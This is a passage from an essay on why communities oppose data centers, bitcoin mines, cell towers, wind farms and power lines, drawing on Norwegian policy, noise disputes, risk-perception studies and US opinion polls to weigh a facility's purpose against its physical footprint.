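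Some newer rules no longer single out mining. In August 2026 the Town of Enfield (2026), also in the Finger Lakes, drafted a moratorium that covers both commercial cryptocurrency mines and "data processing centers".

### Norway's list of useful data centers

Norway has gone furthest in ranking uses of electricity by their value to society. In June 2025 its government said it planned a temporary ban on new data centers that mine cryptocurrency with the most power-intensive technology. The digitalization minister, Karianne Tung, said mining used a lot of power and brought little work or income to local communities (Rasmussen, 2025, *Norway plans temporary ban on power intensive cryptocurrency mining*).

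*The data centre industry*, the Norwegian Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance's strategy for the industry, divides data centers into "ordinary" ones and those that mine cryptocurrency. It describes ordinary data centers, including those used for AI, as a growing industry that Norway should attract. The mining ban was meant to free up power, grid capacity and land for other uses without affecting data centers that society needs. Under this plan, the government would have treated two data centers with the same electrical load differently because of what their computers did.

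The ministry opposed bitcoin mining because it thought the country would benefit more from using the electricity for something else. It didn't exaggerate how much electricity mining uses or call mining immoral.

The ban was slow to come. In 2024, the Norwegian parliament, Stortinget, asked the government to look into one, according to a minister's letter that Stortinget published. In March 2026, it asked for a formal proposal to ban new mining sites but rejected a plan to make every new data center apply for a national license, according to the law firm Schjødt's *New resolutions on data centres from the Norwegian Parliament* (2026). So legislators were still willing to restrict mining and leave other data centers alone. In August, nine operators were mining in 13 data centers, according to *Krypto-krasj på Stortinget* (Kristiansen, 2026).

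By November, distinguishing between data centers by purpose was no longer enough. Data centers with a total demand of 800 megawatts were running, but others had reserved 4,200 megawatts of grid capacity and another 9,100 were in the queue, according to *Regjeringen vil satse på «samfunnsnyttige» datasentre* (Tveitdal, 2026). Together, the reservations and queue equaled more than half of Norway's peak electricity demand of about 25,000 megawatts. *New data center licensing aims to preserve power supplies* (Norway's News in English, 2026) reports that the state grid operator stopped taking new reservations from all data centers until August 2027 at the latest.

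Once the expected footprint grew large enough, the government paused uses it had been encouraging a year earlier. Mining alone could not have caused this. In January 2026, only eight of the 88 registered data centers used 30% or more of their electricity for mining, according to Stortinget's *Innst. 140 S* (2026).

A data center's purpose will still matter when the pause ends. The government now plans to license all data centers, and says that those used for cryptocurrency are unlikely to qualify because it doesn't consider them beneficial to society. Tveitdal reports that Torgeir Micaelsen, who replaced Tung as minister, said most people would agree that a data center that runs health records and the tax system is useful and that one that mines cryptocurrency is not. He admitted that it was hard to say where to draw the line between them. Much of the demand for AI falls between those two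 cases.

On December 3, 2026, a majority in Norway's parliament agreed on a compromise to regulate data centers and end cryptocurrency mining (Holm, 2026, *Now the Norwegian Parliament Wants to Regulate Data Centres*). The wider agreement consists largely of rules about resource footprint. It includes studying whether to charge developers for grid capacity they reserve but don't use, and whether to make data centers pay for new power generation (Teige, 2026, *Flertall for strengere datasenterregler*). Parliament has provisionally scheduled the debate for December 11.

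### Jobs, bills and moving out

Some complaints against miners would be reasonable whatever anyone thought of bitcoin. Their machines fit in shipping containers, so miners can arrive before a utility has time to build for them and leave before it has recovered its costs. A smelter might use more power, but its owner can't easily move it to another state when prices rise.

Mining also employs few people for the electricity it uses, but this distinguishes it more clearly from smelters than from other data centers. Teige cites research by Fafo, a Norwegian foundation, which found that two of the country's largest data centers each supported between 80 and 220 full-time jobs in operation, including staff of customers and suppliers. The largest sites provided the fewest jobs per megawatt. If Norway objected to mining only because it created too few jobs, it should have had similar doubts about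 these data centers from the beginning.

Bitcoin mining can raise or lower other customers' electricity bills. The economists Matteo Benetton, Giovanni Compiani and Adair Morse estimated that it raised the bills of households and small businesses in upstate New York by a total of more than $200 million a year. But in Hadsel, in northern Norway, bills went up after a mine closed. Neighbors had complained for years about the noise of its fans, and it shut in 2024. The mine had helped pay for a grid that other customers also used, so the local grid company lost a large part of its income. It told households to expect to pay about 2,500 to 3,000 kroner ($230 to $280) more a year.

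### The noise at Granbury

The mine near Granbury, in Hood County, Texas, has caused one of the longest disputes about noise. It runs nearly 60,000 computers, and fans cool them day and night. Some people live in mobile homes less than 100 yards away. Measurements of the noise differ a great deal:

| Who measured | What they reported |
|---|---|
| Residents, with their own meters | Just below 85 decibels |
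| A firm paid by the county, October 2024 | About 60 decibels close to the mine, and 35 to 53 in neighborhoods within a mile |
| A firm whose results the company published, September 2024 | Below 85 decibels at all 11 sites |

The gap between 85 and 60 decibels is a factor of more than 300 in sound energy. Part of that gap may come from where and how people measured. A resident may write down the loudest moment on a bad night, while the company's published survey used 15-minute averages from between 11 a.m. and 5 p.m., according to Hood County News (2024). The Texas Tribune reports that the county's firm also warned it could not confirm the mine was running normally during its visit. The legal limit of 85 decibels doesn't help settle whether the noise is tolerable, since The Texas Tribune compares that level to a food blender.

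The complaints could be sincere even if the county's lower figures are right. Dutch residents reported considerable annoyance with wind turbines at 35 to 45 decibels, although most of them approved of wind power. The mine's owner, MARA Holdings, has responded to the noise by extending a 24-foot wall to 2,000 feet and replacing 67% of its fans with liquid cooling, but residents say that neither has helped much.

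Their demands also suggest that the footprint was the main problem. Danny Lakey, who lives about half a mile from the mine and led the campaign against the noise, told The Texas Tribune that the company was welcome to stay if it was quiet. Texas counties can't limit noise but cities can, so Lakey and others tried to turn their neighborhood into a city. In November 2025, 62% of the 138 voters rejected the plan, according to The Texas Tribune. Some residents feared that a new city would also regulate what they did with their own land, so the result doesn't show that most voters could live with the noise.

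Earthjustice, whose lawyers represent the residents, says in *Granbury Residents Demand Answers from MARA’s Bitcoin Mine* that a state judge has since refused to dismiss a lawsuit over the noise. The Dallas Observer's *‘Unbearable’ Noise and Chicken Deaths* reports that another group of neighbors sued in federal court in May 2026. Both suits concern what the noise does to people nearby, and a judge could decide them without considering what the computers are for.

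### When a mine becomes an AI data center

Several mining companies, including Riot in Rockdale, have begun to rent their sites to AI companies, which pay well for land that already has a large grid connection. In Denton, Texas, Core Scientific has been converting a bitcoin mine beside a gas power plant into a data center for CoreWeave, which supplies computing power to AI developers. These conversions look like a natural experiment, because the location and the number of megawatts stay roughly the same while the purpose changes.

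A change of use can alter how officials classify a site. Nscale, the company building a data center for OpenAI near Narvik in Norway, grew out of a bitcoin miner called Arkon Energy, and its older site at Glomfjord used to mine bitcoin. Under the government's 2025 strategy, the change moved the Glomfjord site from the group Norway wanted to stop to the group it wanted to attract, without requiring a smaller grid connection.

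There is little evidence of how neighbors reacted at Rockdale or Denton. A company that replaces the machines on land it already uses may not need new zoning approval, so there may be no hearing for opponents to attend. In that case, a lack of protest wouldn't show that residents approved of the new use or even knew about it.

The footprint also changes when a bitcoin mine becomes an AI data center. Bitcoin miners can switch off when the grid is short of power, but companies that rent computers for AI usually expect them to run all the time, so their landlords install backup generators, which often burn diesel. The landlords also cool the chips differently, which may make the site quieter or louder. A neighbor who tolerated the mine could therefore object to the data center because of its exhaust fumes, and one who hated the mine's fans might welcome the change without caring about AI.

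## Why do people oppose cell towers and wind farms whose purpose they accept?

Most neighbors of a bitcoin mine have no use for bitcoin, so they could be objecting to the mine's purpose, the noise of its cooling fans, or both. The determined local opposition to cell towers and wind farms is harder to explain by their purpose, because nearly everyone uses a mobile phone and most people approve of wind power.

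### Phones and towers

Phones and cell towers (also called base stations) communicate by radio, so both expose people to electromagnetic fields. In *Perception of Mobile Phone and Base Station Risks*, Siegrist, Earle and colleagues (2005) surveyed 1,015 people in Switzerland by telephone about the risks and benefits of nine sources of these fields. Respondents rated high-voltage power lines the riskiest, above both phones and base stations.

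Frequent phone users saw less risk and more benefit than less frequent users. A purpose explanation would predict this, though worry about radiation may also lead people to use their phones less. People who believed they lived near a base station did not rate the risks of base stations significantly differently from anyone else. A footprint explanation does not easily account for this, because it would predict the most worry among people who think they bear a burden.

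Fearing a tower while using a phone may also be less inconsistent than it looks. Hutter, Moshammer and Wallner (2004), in *Public perception of risk concerning celltowers and mobile phones*, asked people at public hearings, and students for comparison, to rate various hazards. People who gave towers a high risk rating tended to give phones one too, with a correlation of 0.76. But nobody holds a hearing about a neighbor's phone. News coverage is lopsided in the same way. Experts consider phones riskier than towers, but Swiss newspapers discussed towers six times as often, according to Schulz, Hartung and colleagues (2012), in *Dangerous Towers, Harmless Phones?*

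In 2008 and 2009, Siegrist and two other researchers asked 503 people in the Zurich area, 94% of whom owned a mobile phone, to rank cards describing possible base stations. Each card gave the station's location, its appearance, the building it would stand on and who would choose the site. The researchers estimated how much each option raised or lowered a card's rank, and measured a feature's importance by the gap between its best and worst options. Location accounted for 35% of the total importance, the decision process for 24%, the building for 23% and appearance for 17%. People preferred a site outside the village to one in the center, a factory to a house, and a decision that involved residents to one the phone company made alone.

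Every card described a structure with the same purpose, so purpose can't explain these preferences. The experiment can't show how many people would have opposed all the towers, because participants had to rank the cards even if they disliked every option.

People prefer distant cell towers partly because they misunderstand the footprint. A phone transmits more weakly when a tower is close, so moving the tower out of the village can increase the radiation that phone users receive. Cousin, Dohle and Siegrist (2011), in *The impact of specific information provision on base station siting preferences*, gave people a booklet about mobile communication. Those who read it then chose sites that would expose phone users to less radiation, a change that did not require a different view of the tower's purpose.

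### Real and sham signals

Some people report headaches, poor sleep or tiredness that they attribute to electromagnetic fields. Researchers can test whether the fields are responsible by comparing a real signal with a sham, in which the equipment transmits nothing. In a double-blind trial, neither the participants nor the experimenters know which is which.

*Does Short-Term Exposure to Mobile Phone Base Station Signals Increase Symptoms* (Eltiti, Wallace and colleagues, 2007) describes an open test of 56 people who considered themselves sensitive and 120 who didn't. Twelve of the sensitive people and six of the others then withdrew, and the rest took double-blind tests. The researchers concluded that sensitive people could not detect the signals and that a standard mobile signal had no short-term effect on their well-being. They saw a reaction to a newer type of signal but dismissed it as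 an artifact. In a letter to the journal, *Sensitivity to Mobile Phone Base Station Signals*, Cohen, Carlo and colleagues (2008) argued that the same data showed real reactions to both signals.

Most of the later evidence supports the original conclusion. In *Electrohypersensitivity* (2025), de Vocht and Röösli describe a review of 40 such trials, in which sensitive people did no better than chance at telling when a signal was on. In some trials, participants who reported symptoms when they knew whether the signal was on showed no effect of it under blind conditions. In some experiments, people reported symptoms after researchers falsely told them that a signal was on.

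Critics object that the trials are too short, use the wrong frequencies or put participants under stress. De Vocht and Röösli reply that many sensitive people say they react within minutes, that some researchers let participants help choose the signal, and that others tested them at home. They cannot answer the objection that truly sensitive people distrust researchers and stay away, because nobody has an independent way to identify such people.

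The trials show that people can sincerely report symptoms that a facility isn't physically causing. They don't show that disapproval of the facility's purpose causes those symptoms, because researchers changed only the signal and what people believed about it. De Vocht and Röösli suggest that many sufferers were already unwell, looked for a cause and settled on electromagnetic fields. In most of the surveys they list, no more than about 5% of people reported being sensitive, so these symptoms can't explain most opposition to towers.

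### Attacks on 5G masts

In the spring of 2020, people began setting fire to mobile phone masts in Britain and several other European countries while theories linking COVID-19 to 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, were spreading. *'Corona? 5G? or both?'*, a study of these theories on Facebook, cites a count of 61 suspected arson attacks in the United Kingdom by April 30. The Global Terrorism Database lists 105 arson attacks on 5G masts during 2020, according to *Terrorist Attacks Against COVID-19-Related Targets during the Pandemic Year 2020*.

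Some of the theories were about a physical effect, such as the claim that 5G reduces the body's ability to absorb oxygen. Others were about a secret purpose for the masts. *Detecting nuance in conspiracy discourse* describes the belief that Bill Gates, the World Health Organization and others were behind a plan involving engineered viruses and deadly vaccines that 5G would activate. One widely shared post claimed that the lockdown was a cover for installing 5G and urged people to destroy the equipment.

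Someone who believes this may use a phone every day and still reject what they think is the tower's real purpose, so owning a phone is an imperfect sign that a person accepts what a tower is for.

*Pylons ablaze* (Jolley and Paterson, 2020) surveyed 601 Britons. People who believed more strongly in a link between 5G and COVID-19 tended to be angrier, and angrier people were more willing to justify violence in response to the supposed link and to say they might take part. These associations were strongest among the most paranoid respondents. But the survey measured everything at one time, so it can't establish that the belief caused the anger. It also doesn't distinguish people who thought 5G was making them ill by accident from those who thought somebody intended the harm. The terrorism database has a similar limitation because it records only what the authorities suspected about the arsonists'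 motives.

### What a hearing can consider

American opponents of a cell tower usually take their case to a local council or zoning board, where the law gives them a reason not to mention radiation. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 bars state and local governments from refusing a tower because of the environmental effects of its radio emissions if the emissions meet federal limits. Courts have read "environmental effects" to include effects on health. Local governments must also put a refusal in writing and support it with substantial evidence in a written record. If that record is full of fears about cancer, the phone company has a good chance of getting the refusal overturned in court.

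Opponents therefore do better to argue about the tower's looks or its effect on property values. The property-value argument can still depend on radiation, because a house may lose value when buyers fear radiation from the tower. In 2003 a federal court in California held that a local government can't rely on a fall in property values caused by that fear.

If 100 people oppose a tower, 80 because they fear radiation and 20 because it is ugly, a competent lawyer would advise all 100 to talk about how ugly it is. If they did, a researcher who counted their comments would wrongly conclude that none of them feared radiation.

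The objections recorded at a hearing may not be the ones that brought people there, partly because the law limits which objections can be considered. In *The 'Social Gap' in Wind Farm Siting Decisions*, Bell, Gray and Haggett (2005) point out that people may also present a private worry as a matter of principle, because appeals to self-interest rarely win public debates. They recommend comparing what opponents argue in public with the reasons they give in private.

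People answering a questionnaire have less reason to choose their words for legal effect. *Close and Connected* surveyed 358 residents of Chino Hills, California, about a high-voltage power line and found that their main concerns were health risks and property values. Power lines differ from cell towers, but both provoke fears about electromagnetic fields.

The same caution applies to data center hearings, where someone who opposes AI may talk about water instead. But because these hearings are about land and water, they also attract people who care about those issues.

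### Majority support and local resistance to wind farms

In the early 2000s, about 80% of the British public supported wind power, but only a quarter of contracted wind capacity was operating. Bell and colleagues call this difference the "social gap". They distinguish it from the "individual gap", in which the same person supports wind power in general but actively opposes a particular wind farm. The usual explanation, that people say "not in my backyard", assumes that the individual gap causes the social gap. Two other explanations are possible, and neither requires anyone to be inconsistent.

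One explanation is that supporters don't speak up, which Bell and colleagues call a "democratic deficit". An opponent gains a lot if writing a letter saves a favorite view, while a supporter knows that one wind farm will make almost no difference to the climate. Planning procedures add to the imbalance, because a developer typically announces a plan and then defends it against criticism. A 1994 consultation on a wind farm at Carno in Wales drew 47 objectors and 40 supporters. A few months later, researchers surveyed a random sample of people living a few miles away and found 74% in favor of an existing wind farm and 23% against it.

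The Carno figures are only suggestive. People often come to like a wind farm once it is running, so the survey may overstate how popular the new wind farm was when developers proposed it. The new wind farm also got permission despite the objections.

The other explanation is "qualified support". Many people favor wind power only if it doesn't spoil the landscape or harm wildlife, but pollsters usually ask only whether they support it. The Campaign to Protect Rural England, for example, welcomed renewable energy in principle as long as it did not damage the beauty and tranquility of the countryside. People with such views can oppose a turbine on a scenic ridge without having changed their minds.

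Bell and colleagues think all three explanations may have some merit. If the democratic deficit explains most of the gap, the people who fight wind farms may never have accepted their purpose, and the apparent conflict would come from comparing one group's poll answers with another group's behavior. If qualified support or self-interest explains it, footprint can outweigh a purpose that people sincerely approve of. This happens to some extent, since turbine noise annoyed Dutch residents who were mostly favorable to wind power.

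British polls suggest that most supporters don't become opponents when the wind farm is local. In NatCen's *Investing in greener homes*, 70% of people in Britain favored building more onshore wind farms. When the UK's energy department, DESNZ (2025), asked that summer how people would feel about one in their own area, 35% said they would be happy, 34% wouldn't mind either way and only 14% would be unhappy. Many national supporters of wind power seem to become indifferent rather than hostile, which fits the democratic deficit better than it fits widespread selfishness.

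However, the share who would be happy had been 43% in spring 2024. People asked to imagine a wind farm may also react differently to a real planning notice. Aitken (2010), in *Why We Still Dont Understand Social Aspects Wind Power*, complained that researchers had built elaborate explanations of the gap without examining who commissioned the polls or how pollsters worded the questions.

*Renewables, Land Use, and Local Opposition in the United States* (Gross, 2020) explains local resistance in terms of footprint. Wind and solar power need at least ten times as much land per unit of power as coal or gas, and developers often build in places that have never had industry. A person could prefer wind to coal and still find that wind brings more construction to their county.

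### One power line, three sources of electricity

Power lines are better than wind farms for testing whether purpose affects support, because a line looks the same whatever kind of power station it serves. In *Are all electrons the same?*, Carley, Ansolabehere and Konisky (2019) told 2,000 Americans that their community's growing demand for electricity would require new transmission lines in their area. One randomly chosen group learned nothing more, while the others learned that the lines would connect either solar and wind farms, natural gas plants or coal plants. Everyone then rated their support from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support).

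| What the new lines would connect | Average support |
|---|---|
| Solar and wind farms | 3.69 |
| Not stated | 3.45 |
| Natural gas plants | 3.33 |
| Coal plants | 3.00 |

Support for the line was 0.69 points higher, or about 0.6 standard deviations, when it was for renewable energy than when it was for coal. This gap is several times the effect of a morally bad reason on judged infection risk in the COVID-19 experiment (0.11). It is among the clearest evidence that purpose can change support for a structure whose own footprint stays the same. People were neutral on average about the line for coal, so its purpose removed their support without producing majority opposition.

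Carley and colleagues explain the result by "contagion", the intuition that things pass on their qualities by touch, so that a line connected to a dirty power plant seems dirty. They point out that the effect remained after they adjusted for people's general opinions of each energy source, but this is weak evidence for contagion. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so opinions of coal were about the same in every group, and adjusting for them should barely change the difference, whatever caused it. A better test would be whether mentioning coal reduced support more among people who dislike coal than among people who like it.

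A simpler explanation is that a person who wants less coal power has a good reason to oppose a line that helps sell it. The same sample rated building coal plants 2.71 and wind plants 3.99. That gap is nearly twice the gap between the ratings of the lines, as we'd expect if people judged a line partly on what it makes possible and partly on the line itself. Some respondents may also have inferred a footprint by imagining a smoky power station at the near end of the line.

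Other surveys also find that a good purpose helps, but that much resistance remains. Electrical Review's *Public support for pylon construction rises when used for renewables* reports a poll of 2,000 British adults commissioned by Neara, which sells software to electricity networks. About one in ten supported new pylons close to home, and about one in five did if the pylons would improve access to clean energy. *An Empirical Analysis of Local Opposition to New Transmission Lines*, a survey experiment across the 27 EU countries by Cohen, Moeltner and colleagues, found that information about a line's positive effects could substantially reduce opposition.

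Americans who imagine a power line in their community also tend to mention benefits. In *Measuring the Current* (2024), a poll by the progressive advocacy group Data for Progress, voters chose the three features that would do most to win their support for a line. Lower bills came first at 56%, then a more reliable grid at 50% and clean energy at 43%. Only 15% chose protecting their view, and 16% chose using little land. But nobody in the sample said they would refuse to support a line, which is hard to reconcile with the fierce opposition that real lines often meet. The question also asked what would gain people's support, which encouraged them to think of benefits.

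### Pipelines for carbon dioxide

Carbon capture and storage means collecting carbon dioxide from power stations or factories and burying it, usually after piping it to the site. Lasse Wallquist and colleagues studied what Swiss people thought of each part of the process in *Public acceptance of CCS system elements* (2012). After reading some information, participants preferred a carbon dioxide pipeline in their neighborhood to a natural gas pipeline, but preferred no pipeline to either, according to Fischer-Hotzel and Schumann (2016), in *Review of European public perception studies pertaining to CO2 transport*. The preference for carbon dioxide over natural gas may be partly about safety, because natural gas can explode and carbon dioxide can't.

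The source of the carbon dioxide also matters. In a German study summarized by the Wuppertal Institute, a research organization, people rated carbon capture more positively if the carbon dioxide came from industry or a biomass plant than if it came from a coal plant. Participants were judging the whole project, though, so they may have been reacting to the coal plant rather than to the pipeline. Fischer-Hotzel and Schumann report that mentioning a pipeline lowered ratings when the carbon dioxide was going to an empty gas field, but made no difference for the other two kinds of storage.

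A newer Swiss experiment kept the purpose the same and changed the means of transport. In November 2025, Betz and Boogen surveyed more than 3,000 people for *Public Perception of CO₂ Transport-Options in Switzerland*, randomly assigning them to read about moving carbon dioxide by train, electric truck or pipeline. Pipelines got the most support, and people were significantly more willing to accept reusing an existing pipeline than building a new one. Only about 10% opposed transporting the gas at all.

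### How large is the effect of purpose?

These studies don't measure purpose and distance on a common scale, but they allow some rough comparisons. Carley and colleagues placed every line "in your area", while the Zurich researchers varied the base station's location but not its purpose. In the Neara poll, a clean-energy purpose raised support for nearby pylons by about ten percentage points. The kind of structure seems to make a bigger difference. In the same summer that 35% of people in the UK said they would be happy with a local wind farm and 14% unhappy, DESNZ (2025) found that only 18% would be happy with new local pylons and substations and 32% unhappy. Net support was therefore 35 points lower for pylons and substations, although they can serve clean energy too. The wording may have widened the gap, because the question described the pylons as large and visible.

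Perceived danger can affect whether people accept a structure. Zaunbrecher, Linzenich and Ziefle (2017), in *A mast is a mast is a mast…?*, asked people to choose among hypothetical sites for pylons and for wind turbines. For both, the number of health complaints described affected people's choices more than location or compensation did.

The line through Chino Hills was part of a project to bring wind power to the Los Angeles area, so it had the purpose Americans liked best in Carley's experiment. Residents who lived close to it were still more likely to oppose it, as were those with more ties to their neighbors. The city asked for the line to go underground, and in 2013 California's utility regulator ordered the power company to bury about 3.5 miles of it.

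## What reasons do opponents of data centers give, and what changed as opposition grew?

Until recently, data centers had broad public approval, as wind farms still do. In March 2025, 65% of American voters supported building them across the country and 14% were opposed, according to Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026). Fewer voters (37%) supported having one on property near their homes, and 40% were opposed. By April 2026, 53% opposed building data centers nationally and almost three-quarters opposed having one near home.

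The longest comparison comes from Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state. In a 2023 poll by The Washington Post and George Mason University's Schar School, 69% of voters there said they would be comfortable with a new data center in their community. Halper, Clement and colleagues report in *In this U.S. hot spot for data centers, voters have turned against them* that only 35% said so when the pollsters repeated the question in March 2026. Among Democrats, the share fell by 44 points to 28%.

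Heatmap, a news site about energy and climate, asked an identically worded question four times in a year. In August 2025, 43% of voters supported a data center near where they lived and 42% opposed it. Opposition rose to 51% in February, about 70% in May and 75% in August 2026, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). POLITICO's *Poll: Data center backlash builds as midterms near* (2026) describes a similar rise. The table shows the share opposed in each series.

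| Poll | Where the data center would be | First reading | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change Research | In the local area | 26% (March 2025) | 65% (April 2026) |
| Heatmap | Near home | 42% (August 2025) | 75% (August 2026) |
| POLITICO | Within three miles of home | 28% (January 2026) | 50% (October 2026) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | In the area | 49% (February–March 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) |

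Every pollster that asked more than once found opposition rising, but comparing one pollster's figure with another's is risky because they asked different questions. Annenberg, for example, let people answer that they neither supported nor opposed a data center, and a quarter did. In June 2026, a Reuters/Ipsos poll covered by EnergyNow (2026) put local opposition at 57%, while Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat to US* put it at 67%. The Milltown Partners poll from May is an exception, with 38% in favor of a data center near their home and 34% against, according to Axios' *New Orleans hits pause on data centers amid AI backlash* (2026). So the 57% that Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* found in late November isn't evidence that opposition had fallen since the midterm elections, when two exit polls found 76%.

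*Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports a March 2026 Gallup finding that 71% of Americans opposed a local data center for AI, while 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant. Opposition to a local nuclear plant has never passed 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001. Nuclear power is the standard example of a technology that people dread, so dread alone would predict more opposition to the nuclear plant. Purpose could explain the result, since a nuclear plant makes electricity and a data center uses it, but so could concern about electricity bills alone.

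### What opponents say is wrong

In April, Gallup asked members of its web panel to explain their views in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned excessive use of resources, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. About a fifth worried about the local quality of life, and a similar share about economic costs such as higher utility bills. Between 14% and 27% mentioned AI itself. The range is wide because Gallup reported two categories of AI concern without showing how many people were in both.

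In January 2026, Pew asked about five possible effects of data centers, none of which concerned AI. Far more people thought data centers were mostly bad than mostly good for the environment (39% to 4%) and for home energy costs (38% to 6%). More people thought they were mostly good than mostly bad for local jobs (25% to 15%) and tax revenue (23% to 12%).

Concerns about AI rank higher when pollsters list them as an option. In an October survey by TrueDot.ai, which OpenAI paid for, 23% of voters chose higher electricity bills as their worry about data centers, 15% chose harms from AI, 15% strain on the grid and 13% water use (Lundry, 2026, *Data Center Doldrums*). In the Milltown poll, two-thirds of voters pointed to rising energy bills, but 59% also complained that the gains from AI would go mainly to corporations (Bove, 2026, *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally are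 fighting a losing battle*). The complaint about corporations is about who benefits, so it is an objection to purpose in the broad sense.

One person can hold several of these objections at once. Sylvia Whitt, a retiree in Charlottesville, told The Washington Post that Virginians would pay for data centers through water, electricity and damage to the environment. She added, "We don't need to pay for corporations to do their internet stuff." A pollster could reasonably classify her objection as being about resource use, cost or who benefits.

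Some of the burdens people report look mistaken. In Loudoun County, where data centers bring in a lot of tax revenue, 51% of voters thought the centers were making tax bills worse, although the county had lowered property taxes by 30% over the past decade. These voters may be overstating the burden, but they could also be right that their bills rose. If the county cut its tax rate by 30% while a house doubled in value, the owner's bill would have gone up by 40%.

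### Masley's case that it is about the buildings

In August 2026, the writer Andy Masley argued that people should take opponents at their word. He thinks the backlash is mostly about data centers themselves and the claims people believe about them, many of which he considers wrong. He acknowledges that this conclusion is convenient for him, but says he would have found it more satisfying if the protests had been about the dangers of AI, which worry him a great deal.

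He also cites a July Fox News poll in which opponents gave their primary reason. By his account, most chose the immediate effects of the buildings. He gives more weight to Gallup's open question because asking only for a primary reason can miss people for whom AI is a second or third concern. At least three-quarters of opponents did not mention AI in their answers to Gallup.

Masley also presents evidence against the idea that people oppose data centers to get back at big technology companies. If that were their motive, they should dislike the companies about as much as the data centers, and they should fight the companies' other buildings too. In the polling he cites, only 5% of Americans strongly disapprove of Google, 7% of Microsoft and 8% of Amazon. The figure for Meta is 22%, but its net rating is still +13, compared with −60 for data centers. Amazon's warehouses would be the obvious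 target for anyone with a grudge against Amazon, but they are among the most popular kinds of building in polls.

This is good evidence that the operator's name is not the main problem. It is much weaker evidence that a building's purpose doesn't matter to opponents, because residents might put up with Amazon's trucks to get next-day delivery but see no comparable benefit from a data center. Masley considers this reply and finds it strange that people who resent a company's reach into their lives would welcome the building that extends it most directly. But they may not resent the company, and may simply want something in return for the burden. Masley partly agrees, writing that people may be readier to criticize data centers because they don't feel they benefit from what happens inside.

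Other polling is less favorable to the companies. In a June Fox News poll, 52% of voters saw Big Tech as a greater threat to the country's future than big government, while 47% saw government as the greater threat. In 2019, only 35% had picked the technology companies. Masley suspects that any industry polls badly with "big" in front of its name. That could explain a low rating, but not why it got worse. Still, a change over seven years does little to explain why opposition to data centers jumped in a single year.

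Masley retracted his claim that support for a data center rose by 31 points when surveyed voters learned that it would reuse the same water for ten years. A commenter pointed out that 31% was the share of people who became more supportive, which would include someone who moved from strongly opposed to somewhat opposed. All 31% could therefore have shifted without any opponent becoming a supporter. The retraction left Masley's argument with no evidence of what happens to opposition when a burden goes away.

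### Why did views of AI stay level?

The timing of the backlash supports Masley. Between Annenberg's two surveys in 2026, four months apart, opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points and support fell from 21% to 14%. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%, a difference too small to distinguish from no change. In both surveys, 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

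Heavy AI users oppose local data centers almost as much as nonusers do, though they are much less pessimistic about AI. Annenberg found that 60% of heavy users opposed a local data center, compared with 64% of those who had not used AI in the past month. Only 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 54% of nonusers. Like phone owners who object to a mast, many heavy users use the service but don't want its equipment nearby. If people had turned against data centers because of AI, their views of AI should have worsened too, and people who like AI should be less opposed.

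A defender of the purpose explanation can reply that a steady attitude may start to matter once people have something to oppose. Someone who thought in 2023 that AI would destroy jobs had no obvious way to act on that belief. When a developer applies to build a data center nearby, that person can attend a hearing and sign a petition. Miquel Vila, the lead analyst at Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, takes this view. He told Bove that some people without a data center nearby now see data centers as "the embodiment of AI" and hope to stop AI by stopping them.

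A hypothetical example shows that this reply can fit Annenberg's numbers. Suppose that half of the people in every group would oppose a nearby data center whatever they thought of AI, which is close to the level of opposition in the spring. Suppose also that by the summer, half of the remaining people who expect AI to do harm oppose the data center solely because of AI. Opposition would then be 60% overall, 63.5% among nonusers and 57% among heavy users. The real figures were 61%, 64% and 60%. In this example, dislike of AI causes the entire rise, yet the gap between heavy users and nonusers is only about six points, which is within the margin of error for groups of this size.

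So the similarity between heavy users and nonusers is weaker evidence against purpose than it first appears. But the example doesn't show that the reply is correct, because people could have directed other grievances at data centers in the same way. Lundry argues that voters were angry about the cost of living, and that a data center was the one part of it they could see and vote against. A better test would be to follow the same people over time and check whether those who feared AI in the spring turned against data centers faster than everyone else.

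Survey results for AI users also differ. In Fox News' June poll, 54% of people who used AI at least weekly favored data centers in their area, compared with 32% of all voters. Annenberg's "neither" option can't explain why support was lower among the heavy users in its poll. Even if every heavy user who did not oppose a data center had supported it, their support would have been only 40%. The two polls defined frequent use differently and sampled different populations, but neither difference seems enough to explain such a large gap.

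*Texans' Opposition to Data Centers Aligns with Their Ambivalence Toward AI* (Henson, 2026) reports that the groups in Texas most opposed to data centers are also more pessimistic about AI. In rural areas, 62% opposed a data center in their community and 55% expected AI to hurt the economy, compared with 45% and 36% in cities. This fits the purpose explanation, but rural Texans are also more likely to have a very large data center proposed near them, and comparing groups can't show that the same individuals hold both views.

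### Bigger sites, higher bills and more news

While views of AI stayed level, data centers were changing. Prince William County, Virginia, spent years defending a plan for a 1,700-acre campus of up to 37 data centers beside a Civil War battlefield before dropping it in the spring of 2026. Pew Research Center's *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas* (2026) reports that 87% of operating data centers are in urban areas, but 67% of planned ones are in rural areas, and 39% of planned ones are in counties that have none yet. Henson notes that earlier data centers in Texas, built for cloud computing and to a lesser extent cryptocurrency, met comparatively little resistance. That could be because people minded those uses less, or because the buildings were smaller and fewer.

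Electricity bills had gone up too, and more people were blaming data centers. Meyer (2026) reports in *The Backlash to the Boom* that the share of Americans who said new data centers had helped drive up power prices rose from 28% in August 2025 to 53% in late May 2026. Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans' least favored development, poll finds* (2026) describes a similar rise between January and July in the share who believed data centers deplete the water supply.

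The belief about bills has some basis. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, identified 130 transmission projects approved in 2024 in seven eastern and midwestern states solely to connect data centers. The projects cost about $4.3 billion, and utilities passed more than 95% of that on to customers in general. But Bove reports that in most of the country, data centers have probably affected prices less than storm damage and utilities' other spending.

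A resident of Oneonta, New York, told a meeting that data centers were to blame for the increase in his utility bill, which rose from $250.13 in October 2025 to $528.57 in July 2026. It is hard to judge the cause from those two bills, because people in New York run air conditioners in July but not in October.

It is also unclear whether the belief about bills turned people against data centers or whether, as the affect heuristic would predict, disliking data centers led people to believe it.

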